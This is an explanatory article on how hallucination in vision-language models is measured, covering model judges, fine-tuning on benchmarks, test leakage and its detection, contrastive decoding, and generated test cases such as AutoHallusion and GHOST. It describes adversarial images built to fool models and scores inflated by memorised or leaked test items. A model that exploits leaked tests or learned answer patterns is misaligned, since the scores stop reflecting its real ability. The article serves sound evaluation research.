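Part of the problem may be the instructions, under which GPT-4 had to call an answer "correct" if it did not conflict with the reference and "unclear" if it was unclear. An evasive answer often fits both descriptions, and the choice affects the score because an unclear answer counts as wrong when the model has a picture.

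Newer judges can still apply the wrong standard. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), which covers text-only questions, recommends telling the judge to distinguish claims that contradict the reference from claims the reference doesn't mention. It also recommends testing the judge on a small set of human-graded answers, however capable the judge is. *PVFH-Bench* tested its judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, this way and found that it agreed with human graders on 95.5% of 200 answers.

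Scores computed without a language model can also be unreliable. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examined the official automatic scores of four open models on short-answer tests. On ST-VQA, which is about text in photographs, a language model reviewed the answers that the official grader had rejected and accepted 28 to 48% of them. Counting these answers as correct raised the models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points but barely changed their order. The corrected scores aren't certain either, because they depend on a language model's judgment.

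Model judges seem to do better with narrow tasks. On MMHal and GAVIE, GPT-4o gave each answer an overall hallucination score, and these scores varied between runs and matched human judgments only moderately. For HQH, Yan and colleagues asked it whether the main answer matched the reference, and then how many other claims contradicted the picture. The narrower tasks probably explain much of HQH's higher reliability, although its questions also differ.

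The second question detects errors that a yes/no score misses. GLM-4V-9B's main answer was wrong on 32.1% of HQH's questions, but 42.2% of its responses contained a hallucination somewhere. On HallusionBench, a model that correctly answers "no" and then invents a reason can still get full credit.

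## What happens when models are trained on corner cases?

Wu and colleagues' second objection to hand-crafted cases is that fine-tuning on them (training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples) "could undermine their validity". They also warn that small benchmarks may lead to overfitting, where a model learns the particular examples instead of the skill. They don't test either claim. They do expect that training on enough varied cases could reduce hallucination.

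A benchmark can influence a model in three ways, and each can raise the score without making the model hallucinate less elsewhere.

| What happens | How the score can mislead | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers fine-tune on a benchmark's training questions | The model learns what kind of answer these questions usually need | Questions of another kind, written by other people |
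| Test questions end up in the training data by accident | The model recalls the answers | New edits of the same pictures, with different correct answers |
| Developers choose methods by their benchmark score | The chosen method suits the test's mix of answers, or was lucky | A benchmark that nobody consulted before making the choice |

### Fine-tuning on HaloQuest

HaloQuest's 7,140 training questions share no images with its test questions. Wang and colleagues first trained four models on VQA v2, a large collection of ordinary questions about photographs. They then trained them further on a mixture of VQA v2 and HaloQuest. These are the accuracies before and after the second stage, in per cent, with people grading the HaloQuest answers:

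| Model | HaloQuest, before | HaloQuest, after | VQA v2, before | VQA v2, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP2 8B | 11.2 | 33.9 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl1 7B | 9.7 | 25.8 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| MiniGPT4 7B | 10.5 | 26.6 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| MiniGPT4 13B | 18.3 | 35.5 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

The gains are large, but none of the four models reached the 35.9% that BEiT-3 scored with no HaloQuest training. The models' VQA v2 scores held steady, so they hadn't just learned to reject every question. But VQA v2 was part of the training mixture, so those scores can't rule out a loss of other skills.

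For about 70% of the test questions, the right answer is that the object isn't there or that the picture doesn't show enough to tell. A model could therefore improve a lot by learning that questions in this style usually need such an answer. BLIP2's results fit this explanation. After training, its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 33.0% on false premises and from 1.7% to 29.8% on questions with too little context, but only from 26.8% to 38.3% on questions about subtle details. However, MiniGPT4 13B improved most on subtle details, from 10.4% to 31.2%, so learning this pattern can't explain all the gains.

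The best evidence that the training helped more widely comes from POPE's yes/no questions, which Wang and colleagues asked about photographs from Visual Genome. On the random version, MiniGPT4's accuracy rose from 72% to 80% and its F1 from 73% to 79%. If half the correct answers were "yes", as is usual for POPE, these figures imply that it wrongly reported absent objects about 32% of the time before training and 15% after. It recognised about 75% of present objects both before and after training. A shift towards answering "no" would have lowered that percentage, so the model seems to have become better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones. Wang and colleagues call the comparison model only "the baseline", so some of the improvement may be due to VQA v2.

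### Fine-tuning on DASH's images

Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on web pictures that DASH had found by searching for the model's false "yes" answers. For each object, they used 200 pictures without it, where the correct answer was "no", and 400 with it. They kept DASH-B's images out of the training set.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DASH-B, accuracy | 56.4% | 68.0% |
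| AMBER, questions about whether objects exist | 93.2% | 95.4% |
| R-Bench | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| POPE | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| Captioning, average score on two tests | 101.0 | 99.2 |
| General questions, average of two tests | 70.4% | 69.5% |

The improvement shrank quickly as the test became less like the training data. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the model made about a third fewer errors, but the gain on R-Bench was tiny and the POPE score fell by 0.8 points. That drop is too small to matter much, given POPE's labelling mistakes, but a model that had become much better at recognising when objects are absent should have improved on POPE.

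Even the gain on DASH-B is uncertain, because the paper gives two baselines for the original PaliGemma. Another of its tables lists the model at 62.0%, which would cut the gain from 11.6 points to 6.0. In both baselines, the model correctly denied 26.4% of absent objects, and this rose to 45.9% after training. The baselines differ on objects that were present. The model recognised either 86.4% or 97.7% of these before training, and 90.0% after. If the 97.7% figure is right, some of the improvement came from answering "no" more often.

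An earlier attempt shows this trade-off. Augustin and colleagues held back one group of similar pictures for each object. All of these pictures had fooled PaliGemma, so its initial score on them was 0%. After training with a first set of positive examples, it got 77.7% of the held-back pictures right, but its recognition of present objects in three standard collections fell from 81.1% to 76.0%. The researchers then replaced some of the positive examples with pictures from Objects365, one of those collections. In this version, which is the one in the table, recognition rose to 85.1%, but the score on the held-back pictures was only 57.6%.

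The rise from 0% to 57.6% also needs a comparison, because almost any change to a model will correct some of the answers in a set that contains only its mistakes. PaliGemma had already stopped answering "yes" on more than a quarter of DASH's pictures when the question was reworded. Fine-tuning it on unrelated pictures would show how much of the rise came from DASH's examples.

### What happens when test questions leak?

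HaloQuest and DASH both kept their test pictures out of training. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test pictures. One experiment used NaturalBench, which has pairs of similar photographs that need different answers. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on one photograph from each pair and tested it on both.

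| Model | Photographs used in training | Their counterparts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 65.63% | 65.89% |
| After one pass through the data | 79.95% | 58.79% |
| After three passes | 98.63% | 53.05% |

The model became almost perfect on the photographs it had trained on and nearly 13 points worse on their counterparts. This supports Wu and colleagues' warning, at least for repeated training on a small benchmark. It also shows why control pairs offer limited protection. HallusionBench's pair accuracy would detect a model that had memorised only the original pictures, but the edited ones are public too, and a model that had memorised both would get the pair right.

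Smaller leaks are common. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that every benchmark it examined had images that also appeared in pretraining datasets. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) compared the images in four open training collections with those in 66 public test sets. They found close matches for 1.02% of the images in their own collection and 2.15% to 3.05% in the other three. Removing the matches lowered scores by 1.6% to 3.7%. They released their collection with the matches still in it because a matching image doesn't prove that the test question leaked too.

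Other developers report very little overlap. *Bee* (2025) found 29 possible matches among 66,682 test items. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) compared 13-word sequences and image fingerprints, and dropped 1,227 training examples that matched test items. The amount of leakage seems to depend on the training set and how carefully developers cleaned it.

The most extreme recent case involves text-only benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had only the first main stage of training. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, then continued the text. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Over many runs it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a typo in one problem. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell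 from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This adjustment is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway, but the reproduced questions are hard to explain without leakage.

### Can we detect leaks in vision-language models?

Recitation is less useful for a test with images, since a model that answers in text can't reproduce the picture. Park and colleagues change the picture instead:

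1. They choose one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question as the new correct answer.
2. GPT-4o describes a version of the picture that fits the new answer.
3. An image generator draws it, following the outlines of the original. If the question is about a speed limit, for example, the sign might now show 45 instead of 35.
4. People discard pictures that don't clearly support one answer.

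A model that scores lower on the new pictures than on the original ones counts as contaminated. On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B was trained on the test for three passes. Before this training, it scored 62.02% on the original pictures and 78.18% on the new ones, which were often easier to read. Afterward, it scored 98.99% on the original pictures and 55.96% on the new ones.

The method caught every model that the researchers had fine-tuned on a test, while the older methods they tried missed some or gave inconsistent results. The signal was much weaker when they mixed the test into a set of 665,000 training examples and trained for one pass. The model's score on the originals didn't rise, and its score on the new pictures was only 1.82 points lower, a difference of eight pictures out of 440 that could easily be chance. Leakage on this scale may be hard to detect.

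Contamination detectors need testing on cases where the answer is known. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) audited models on medical images and found that some popular detectors failed under controlled conditions. It recommends never relying on two of them without an outside baseline.

No published study appears to confirm or rule out that HallusionBench's questions entered a model's training data. The questions have been public since 2023, and many developers don't disclose what they train on, so it would be surprising if no model had been trained on them, though a high score alone doesn't prove that a model was.

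It is also hard to check whether a model was trained on HallusionBench. Many of the benchmark's original pictures, such as the classic illusions, were on the web before it existed, so finding them in a training set is weak evidence that the model was trained on the benchmark itself. Park and colleagues' rule wouldn't work with HallusionBench's own edits either. A model can do worse on the edited pictures because it has memorised the famous originals, as GPT-5 does with illusions, even if it was never trained on the benchmark.

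A fairer check would compare HallusionBench's published edits with new ones of the same kind and difficulty. A model that relies on general knowledge should do about equally badly on both, while one that has memorised the benchmark should do better on the published edits.

### Choosing methods by their score

A benchmark can affect a model even if none of its questions enter the training data. Suppose a team tries ten equally good versions of a model and keeps the one with the best HallusionBench score. The standard error for accuracy per question is about 1.4 points. If the ten scores varied independently by that much, the chosen version would score about two points above its true level on average. In practice, the versions would share many errors, so the effect would be smaller.

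Contrastive decoding shows how a whole line of research can be misled in a similar way. This family of methods adjusts a model's output without retraining it. The best-known version, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model once with the real picture and once with a noisy copy. The idea is that the noisy copy leaves the model to rely on its language prior, so subtracting that result should remove the prior's influence:

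adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with real picture − α × score with noisy picture

The program calculates this for every possible next token. The value of α, often set to 1, controls the strength of the adjustment. For a yes/no question, we can apply the formula to the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". If that difference is −0.5 with the real picture and −2 with the noisy one, then with α = 1 the adjusted difference is 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

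Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that this was the usual direction. With noisy pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly answered "no", so subtracting those scores pushed it towards "yes". Whether this helped on POPE, where half the correct answers are "yes", depended on how the model leaned beforehand:

| | COCO photographs, random version | GQA photographs, adversarial version |
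| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without VCD | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy with VCD | 88.6% | 78.0% |
| "Yes" answers without VCD | 39.2% | 54.0% |
| "Yes" answers with VCD | 46.4% | 63.3% |

Yin and colleagues then tried a sham method that changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. It scored 89.6% on the COCO questions, a point more than VCD.

They identified a second source of improvement. Many earlier comparisons had let the model pick its answer at random according to the probabilities. VCD includes a rule, unrelated to the noisy picture, that removes any token much less likely than the top one, so the model usually gives its most probable answer. In tests with three models on GQA, this rule alone produced about 70% of VCD's average gain.

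A sham method matches VCD on POPE, so the gains there don't require less hallucination, but VCD might still have reduced it. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, by checking whether VCD pushed harder against LLaVA-1.5-7B's false "yes" answers than against its true ones. VCD did not measurably do so, and it pushed 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes". Adding the same constant to the "yes" score for every question raised POPE accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three contrastive methods achieved.

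VCD did no better on captions. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated 8.9% of the objects it mentioned with VCD, compared with 7.3% when it chose the most probable token each time. The case for VCD now looks very weak, but other contrastive methods might still help newer models, because Bendre and colleagues examined the inner workings of only one old model.

HallusionBench could mislead developers in the same way. "Yes" is the correct answer to only about 42% of its questions, so a method that merely made a model answer "no" more often could raise the score of a model with a yes bias, such as LLaVA-1.5. This would be easier to spot if developers reported the share of "yes" answers before and after applying the method, along with the number of right answers that became wrong.

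Developers can also report results separately for benchmarks that didn't guide their choices. DatologyAI, a data-curation company, did this in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026). Its selection of training data raised the average score by 15.4 points on 11 benchmarks that had guided the selection and by 7.2 points on nine that hadn't. Much of the difference came from four object-location tests in the first group. Without them, that group's gain was 4.8 points, so there is little sign that the company's choices helped only on the benchmarks that guided them.

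## Do automatically generated cases generalise better?

Wu and colleagues built AutoHallusion to address their own objections to hand-crafted benchmarks. If a program can easily produce new cases, researchers don't have to rely on a small set that people chose, and they can replace a test once it has leaked. But whether the new cases generalise better depends on why they fool models, and on whether the same failures occur in other models and in unedited pictures.

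### How does AutoHallusion make a case?

The program works against one target model at a time:

1. It gives the target model the name of a scene, such as a messy office, and the model lists what the scene might contain. The image generator DALL-E 3 draws it, and an object detector checks which objects are there. In a second version, the scenes are 126 photographs from COCO.
2. Using text alone, it probes which other objects the model expects or doesn't expect in that scene.
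3. It edits the picture to contradict the expectation.
4. It asks the model whether certain objects are in the edited picture and where they are.

Wu and colleagues write the goal as an optimisation problem:

maximise d[M(I, Q), y]

subject to d[M(I, Q), L(C, Q)] ≤ ε

Here M(I, Q) is the model's answer about the objects Q in the image I, and y is the true answer. L(C, Q) is the answer that the language part of the model gives from only a text description C of the scene. The distance d is small when two answers agree and large when they conflict. The ideal case therefore produces an answer that is as wrong as possible but close to the one the model would have given without the image. The description must not mention the objects in Q, because the language model would then just repeat the description.

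The program doesn't solve this problem directly. Instead, it looks for objects whose probability given the scene, P(Q | C), is very low or very high, and uses one of three strategies:

| Strategy | Edit | Object chosen | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal object insertion | Adds something that doesn't belong | Largest total distance | A sheep in an office |
| Paired object insertion | Adds one of two things that go together, then asks about the other | Smallest single distance | A salt shaker without a pepper shaker |
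| Correlated object removal | Erases something that belongs | Smallest total distance | Bar stools missing from a kitchen |

Each distance measures how far an object's presence is from what the language model predicts. Suppose 0 means the model predicts that the object is certainly present, and 1 that it is certainly absent. In an office with a monitor and a desk, a keyboard might have distances of 0.1 from the monitor and 0.3 from the desk, and a cooking pot 0.9 and 1.0. The totals are 0.4 for the keyboard and 1.9 for the cooking pot, so the program would insert the cooking pot or remove the keyboard. For a pair, the program uses only the smallest distance, which here is the 0.1 between keyboard and monitor.

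The program generates several questions about whether an object is in the image. The first might be "Is there a sheep in this image?", and the next might repeat that question after a caption that the target model wrote. For pairs of objects, it also generates a version that names the inserted partner first. Questions about position, such as whether the object is to the right of a mirror, identify the object by name or description.

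### What counts as a success?

A case counts as a success if the model fails either of two tests. The correctness test compares each answer with the one the edit implies. The consistency test checks for conflicts between the model's answers to the same question, or between an answer and the model's own caption. The consistency test still works when an edit has gone wrong, because two contradictory answers can't both be right.

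One test image shows a person pasted into a street at night. GPT-4V correctly answered that there was no smartphone. When the question began by mentioning the person, the model answered that the person seemed to be holding a smartphone while running. The method is meant to find this kind of failure, since people and smartphones often appear together.

The sheep in the office is a less convincing example. GPT-4V first answered that there was a sheep, which seemed to have been "digitally added". After a caption that called the animal a goat, it answered that there was a goat and no sheep. This counts as a hallucination because the answers conflict, but GPT-4V detected the out-of-place animal both times, and its mistake was about the species. The objective also requires a wrong answer to match what the model would have said without the picture, but the tests don't check this.

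AutoHallusion's success rates are 97.7% for generated scenes and 98.7% for scenes from COCO, averaged over five models and the three strategies. These are shares of cases in which at least one thing went wrong, not shares of wrong answers. If a model gets 66% of questions right and its errors are independent, its chance of making at least one error in a case with eight questions is:

1 − 0.66⁸ = 96%

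Wu and colleagues checked their cases by hand and turned them into a benchmark, on which GPT-4V answered 66.0% of questions correctly. They also report that it took about 2.5 questions on average to produce a hallucination. A success rate near 100% at producing hallucinations is therefore compatible with a model that usually answers correctly.

The grading adds some uncertainty. GPT-4V graded the answers, including its own. In a manual check of the successful cases, 92.6% of the questions and answers had been graded correctly.

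### Do the cases fool models for the intended reason?

If broken expectations cause the failures, objects that clash with the scene should cause more of them than objects that fit. Wu and colleagues tested this on GPT-4V with 200 cases of each kind. These are the shares of cases with each type of failure:

| Inserted object | Any failure | Wrong about existence | Wrong about position | Conflicting answers |
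| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 96.0% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 92.5% |
| Random | 98.5% | 50.5% | 74.9% | 93.5% |
| Fits the scene | 93.0% | 27.5% | 70.9% | 90.0% |

The overall success rate hardly depends on the choice of object. Random objects succeeded in only five more cases than abnormal ones, and even objects that fit the scene led to a failure 93% of the time.

The existence column does support the explanation. GPT-4V was wrong about abnormal objects more than twice as often as about fitting ones, and the gap between abnormal and random objects is also probably too large to be chance. A model answering without the picture would show the same pattern, because the expected answer is also correct for an object like a keyboard in an office.

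Errors about position and conflicts between answers don't follow this pattern, so they probably have other causes. In one case, the program pasted a stop sign into a picture of a bedroom and asked whether the sign was to the right of a round mirror. GPT-4V correctly described the sign as in the middle of the picture and the mirror as on the left, but wrongly concluded that the sign was not to the right of the mirror.

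Poor vision also explains some of the existence errors. The inserted objects were normally 200 by 200 pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 picture, or about 4% of its area. Doubling their width and height cut the share of cases with a wrong existence answer from 62.0% to 43.5%, while halving them raised it to 78.5%. The objects were equally out of place at every size, so the change must come from how easy they were to see.

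The pictures are also obviously edited. The program pastes a cut-out object into the scene because this always works, whereas an image generator might fail to add the object. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the result looks hand-made, and GPT-4V's answers often mentioned the pasting. A model could have trouble with these collages but not with a photograph of a real sheep in an office. The COCO version doesn't settle this, because its photographs also contain pasted objects or erased areas.

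Automation hasn't made the test broad, either. The questions cover only existence and position, not colour, pattern or condition, whereas HallusionBench also includes charts, maps and frame sequences. The program reduces human influence over which objects go into which scenes, but people designed the three strategies and so still chose the kinds of failure the test looks for.

### Do cases made with one model fool others?

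Normally, each model faced cases built from its own expectations. In another experiment, all the models received the cases built with GPT-4V. For the four other models, the overall success rate barely moved, from an average of 98.1% on their own cases to 97.6% on GPT-4V's. Because that measure is so easy to satisfy, wrong answers about existence are more informative:

| Strategy | Other models, own cases | Other models, GPT-4V's cases | GPT-4V, own cases |
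| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal insertion | 83.6% | 70.2% | 62.0% |
| Paired insertion | 95.8% | 74.6% | 60.5% |
| Removal | 78.3% | 76.6% | 68.5% |

Models erred more often on cases tailored to them, at least for insertions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the models' priors, since an object that is improbable under one model's prior may be less so under another's. Claude 3 was an exception, doing about equally badly on both sets.

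Still, GPT-4V's cases fooled the other models more often on average than they fooled GPT-4V, so the failures are not specific to the model that chose the objects. This doesn't prove that the models share expectations, because a small pasted object is hard to recognise no matter how it was chosen.

### Do AutoHallusion and HallusionBench rank models alike?

Five models appear in both papers, which allows a rough comparison of overall accuracy. The HallusionBench scores are those Guan and colleagues obtained with GPT-4 as the grader.

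| Model | HallusionBench | AutoHallusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 65.28% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3 | 56.86% | 37.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.94% | 44.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 36.85% | 51.4% |
| MiniGPT4 | 35.78% | 51.0% |

GPT-4V came first on both, but the rank correlation is only about 0.1. Claude 3 fell from second place to last, doing worse than a coin flip would on yes/no questions.

Five models are far too few to conclude that the tests measure different things. Leaving out just Claude 3 raises the correlation to 0.4. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.7 or more would come up by chance about 12% of the time, so even a high value would have been weak evidence that the tests agree.

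The tests weren't run under the same conditions either. HallusionBench used GPT-4V from October 2023, while AutoHallusion used the later Turbo version. HallusionBench's grader could call an answer unclear, but AutoHallusion's could not. AutoHallusion's benchmark also came from experiments on these same five models, so selection may have affected the models' ranking. The comparison doesn't support the idea that hand-crafted and generated tests are interchangeable, but it can't rule it out.

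Other generated tests give mixed results. *PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to help write 102,564 yes/no questions, mostly about COCO photographs. For each photograph, a program picks a wrong answer that looks plausible in that picture, and people check it. For example, if a black motorcycle stands in front of a red bus, the question is whether the motorcycle is red.

Seven models have scores on PhD, POPE and AMBER, a benchmark of hand-annotated photographs. Across these models, the rank correlation is about 0.88 between PhD and POPE, and 0.96 between PhD and AMBER. But five of the seven are versions of LLaVA, which mostly improved from one release to the next. A bias towards answering "yes" may also explain much of the agreement. Among all the models Liu and colleagues tested, those that answered "yes" more often almost always scored lower on PhD, with a rank correlation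 of −0.99.

Two benchmarks can rank models in the same order but show different gaps between them. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen-VL scored nearly the same on POPE (0.88 and 0.86), but GPT-4o scored much higher on PhD (0.812 compared with 0.488).

PhD also has 750 generated pictures that contradict common sense, such as a car with square wheels. LLaVA-1.5 scored higher on these (0.534) than on the ordinary photographs (0.443). Its score on the photographs fell to 0.011 when a text that contradicted the photograph came before the question.

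### Do results on generated pictures match results on photographs?

A fair comparison needs generated pictures and photographs of the same things. *ODE* (Tu, Hu and Sang, 2024) compared three sources with the same kinds of content: COCO photographs, recent internet photographs and generated pictures. Models hallucinated about equally often on the generated pictures and the recent photographs, and less often on COCO. The researchers suspect that the models had seen the COCO photographs during training, although the recent photographs may also have been harder in some other way.

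More recent models also hallucinate at similar rates on generated and other images. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from six models to 750 questions about AI-generated images and 750 about other images. The answers contained at least one hallucinated word 58.04% of the time for the generated images and 56.07% for the others. The questions came from existing datasets, some designed to be difficult, and weren't the same for both kinds of image, so some of the similarity may be coincidence. Neither study gives any sign that models hallucinate more or less about an image merely because it was generated.

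ODE uses a record of how often objects appear together to pick pairs that are common, uncommon, random or absent from the record. An image generator draws each pair, such as a dog and a frisbee, and a detector rejects pictures in which either object is unclear. Because ODE can keep generating pictures of new pairs, a model being tested is unlikely to have seen them in training.

The same five models were tested on both ODE and AMBER, from which ODE takes its list of objects. On ODE's common pairs, the rank correlation with AMBER is 0.7 for yes/no questions about whether objects exist, but −0.1 for hallucinations in captions. Both numbers are imprecise with only five models, but the caption result is a reason not to assume that a generated test will rank models the way a test with photographs does, even when the objects are familiar.

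The models also did much worse on ODE than on AMBER. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 34.4% of its captions on AMBER and 82.7% on ODE's common pairs. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose from 7.7% to 38.9%, but some of that increase may be because captions mention fewer objects when each picture is built around two things, as in ODE. One invented object is 33% of three mentions but only 10% of ten.

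### Do later generated tests transfer between models?

The most direct test comes from Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*. Their program starts with a COCO photograph that lacks some object, such as a knife, and in which the target model correctly denies the object. It represents the photograph as a vector and adjusts this vector to lower the following quantity:

loss = −log P(model answers "yes") + λ₁ × similarity to the object + λ₂ × (distance from the original)²

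The first term pushes the model towards reporting a knife. The second discourages the program from adding a knife to the picture, and the third keeps the picture close to the original. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. An image generator then turns the vector back into a picture, and an object detector rejects any picture in which it finds a knife.

The method fooled its three target models with 28.1% to 32.4% of the photographs it started from. The researchers then showed the successful pictures to other models. These are the transfer rates:

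| Model tested | Pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL | Pictures made for GLM-4.1V | Pictures made for LLaVA-1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.1V | 72.0% | – | 50.5% |
| Aya | 71.1% | 67.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 63.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 65.8% | 69.1% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 62.2% | 57.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6% | 53.8% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | 63.2% | 52.6% |

Some of the "yes" answers may be right. When 40 people looked at the pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL, they answered that the object was absent 86.3% of the time. Even if 13.7% of the pictures did contain the object and GPT-4o recognised it in all of them, GPT-4o would still have been wrong about more than half of the set. On ordinary photographs, models wrongly report absent objects only a few per cent of the time, so an error rate this high is strong evidence that the models share a weakness.

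The models' shared weakness may be visual rather than a language prior. In one example, the program reshaped a banana's stem to resemble the edge of a knife, and several models then reported a knife. Mistaking one shape for another is closer to what HallusionBench calls a visual illusion error.

Generated pictures can also transfer well between models without being typical of ordinary pictures. Yazdan Parast and colleagues ran DASH, which searches for existing pictures that fool a model, on 118,000 COCO photographs. Its two versions found a total of 99 hallucinations for Qwen2.5-VL, whereas GHOST started from 9,423 photographs and generated 2,816 pictures that fooled the model. DASH was designed for a far larger collection and doesn't find every failure, but the difference shows how easily a program can produce failures that are rare among ordinary pictures.

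Training results give some evidence of a link between generated cases and errors on ordinary pictures. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on GHOST's pictures raised its POPE score from 88.7 to 93.2. The share of hallucinated objects in its captions fell from 3% to 2.6%, and its score on general questions hardly changed. By contrast, fine-tuning PaliGemma on DASH's pictures slightly lowered its POPE score. But GHOST's pictures, like POPE's, are based on COCO photographs and objects, so Qwen's gain is weak evidence of improvement on other kinds of image. The GHOST researchers call their fine-tuning experiment a "small toy setup".

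Some newer tests adapt to the model as they run. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* presents a method that starts with 2,170 questions and learns which changes make a model hallucinate most. These changes can include adding irrelevant text, a false claim from a supposed authority, distracting backgrounds or extra copies of the picture. Models hallucinated more on the changed questions than on the originals.

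This makes the test hard to memorise, but it brings back the selection problem, because the program selects for whatever makes the model fail. The changes also made the average prompt about 17 times as long, so a model that fails on such a prompt may have trouble with long inputs rather than with the picture.

### Are the errors people write like the ones models make?

People can also write the answers instead of the questions, as Mickus and colleagues did for SHEEP, a dataset published in August 2026. It contains 1,600 answers with deliberate errors and 18,400 answers from five models, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. People wrote 400 of the answers with deliberate errors from scratch. A program then translated each of those into the other three languages, and people checked the translations.

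SHEEP tests detectors, which are programs that look for hallucinations in existing answers. It doesn't test how often models hallucinate. In the human-written part, the writers added errors on purpose and aimed for an equal number of each type, so that part can't show how common those errors are in real use.

To find out whether human-written errors can stand in for real ones, the researchers used ten vision-language models as detectors in each of the four languages. This gave 40 F1 scores for the human-written answers and 40 for each model's answers. The correlations between the human-written scores and those for the five models were:

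| Source of the answers | Correlation with human-written answers |
| --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.92 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.80 |
| InternVL3 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.71 |

A detector that did well on human-written errors therefore usually did well on real ones too. The correlations between different models' answers were mostly lower, about 0.66 to 0.83, so human-written answers were at least as good a substitute as an arbitrary model's. For Qwen3-VL, though, MiniCPM's answers were a better guide (0.77) than human-written ones.

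The 40 scores aren't independent, because the same ten detectors appear in every language. The detectors also range from models with 2 billion parameters to one with 38 billion, and such a wide range of ability tends to raise a correlation. Detectors of similar ability might be harder to rank.

Absolute scores generalised less well. Gemma 3 correctly identified the type of error, or its absence, in 66.4% of the human-written answers but only 45.9% to 57.4% of the models' answers. Human annotators also agreed more often on whether a human-written answer contained a hallucination. Deliberate errors seem to be clearer than natural ones, so a detector tested only on deliberate errors could look more accurate than it is.

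Shi and colleagues also avoid written errors, because errors inserted into answers may be distributed differently from the mistakes models make themselves. HalluWord therefore contains only unedited answers. But a detector trained on one model's real errors may still work less well on other models. The researchers trained a detector on LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations and adapted it to five other models without labels for those models' errors. Its F1 score was 67.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and between 42.1% and 55.6% for the others.

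Much of that drop probably occurred because the newer models' answers are harder to judge, since detectors trained on labelled answers from those models also scored lower on them than on LLaVA-1.5's. The adapted detector was only 2.5 points behind the best of these detectors on InternVL2's answers but 12 points behind on GLM-4.6V-Flash's, so some of what it had learned was specific to LLaVA-1.5's mistakes.
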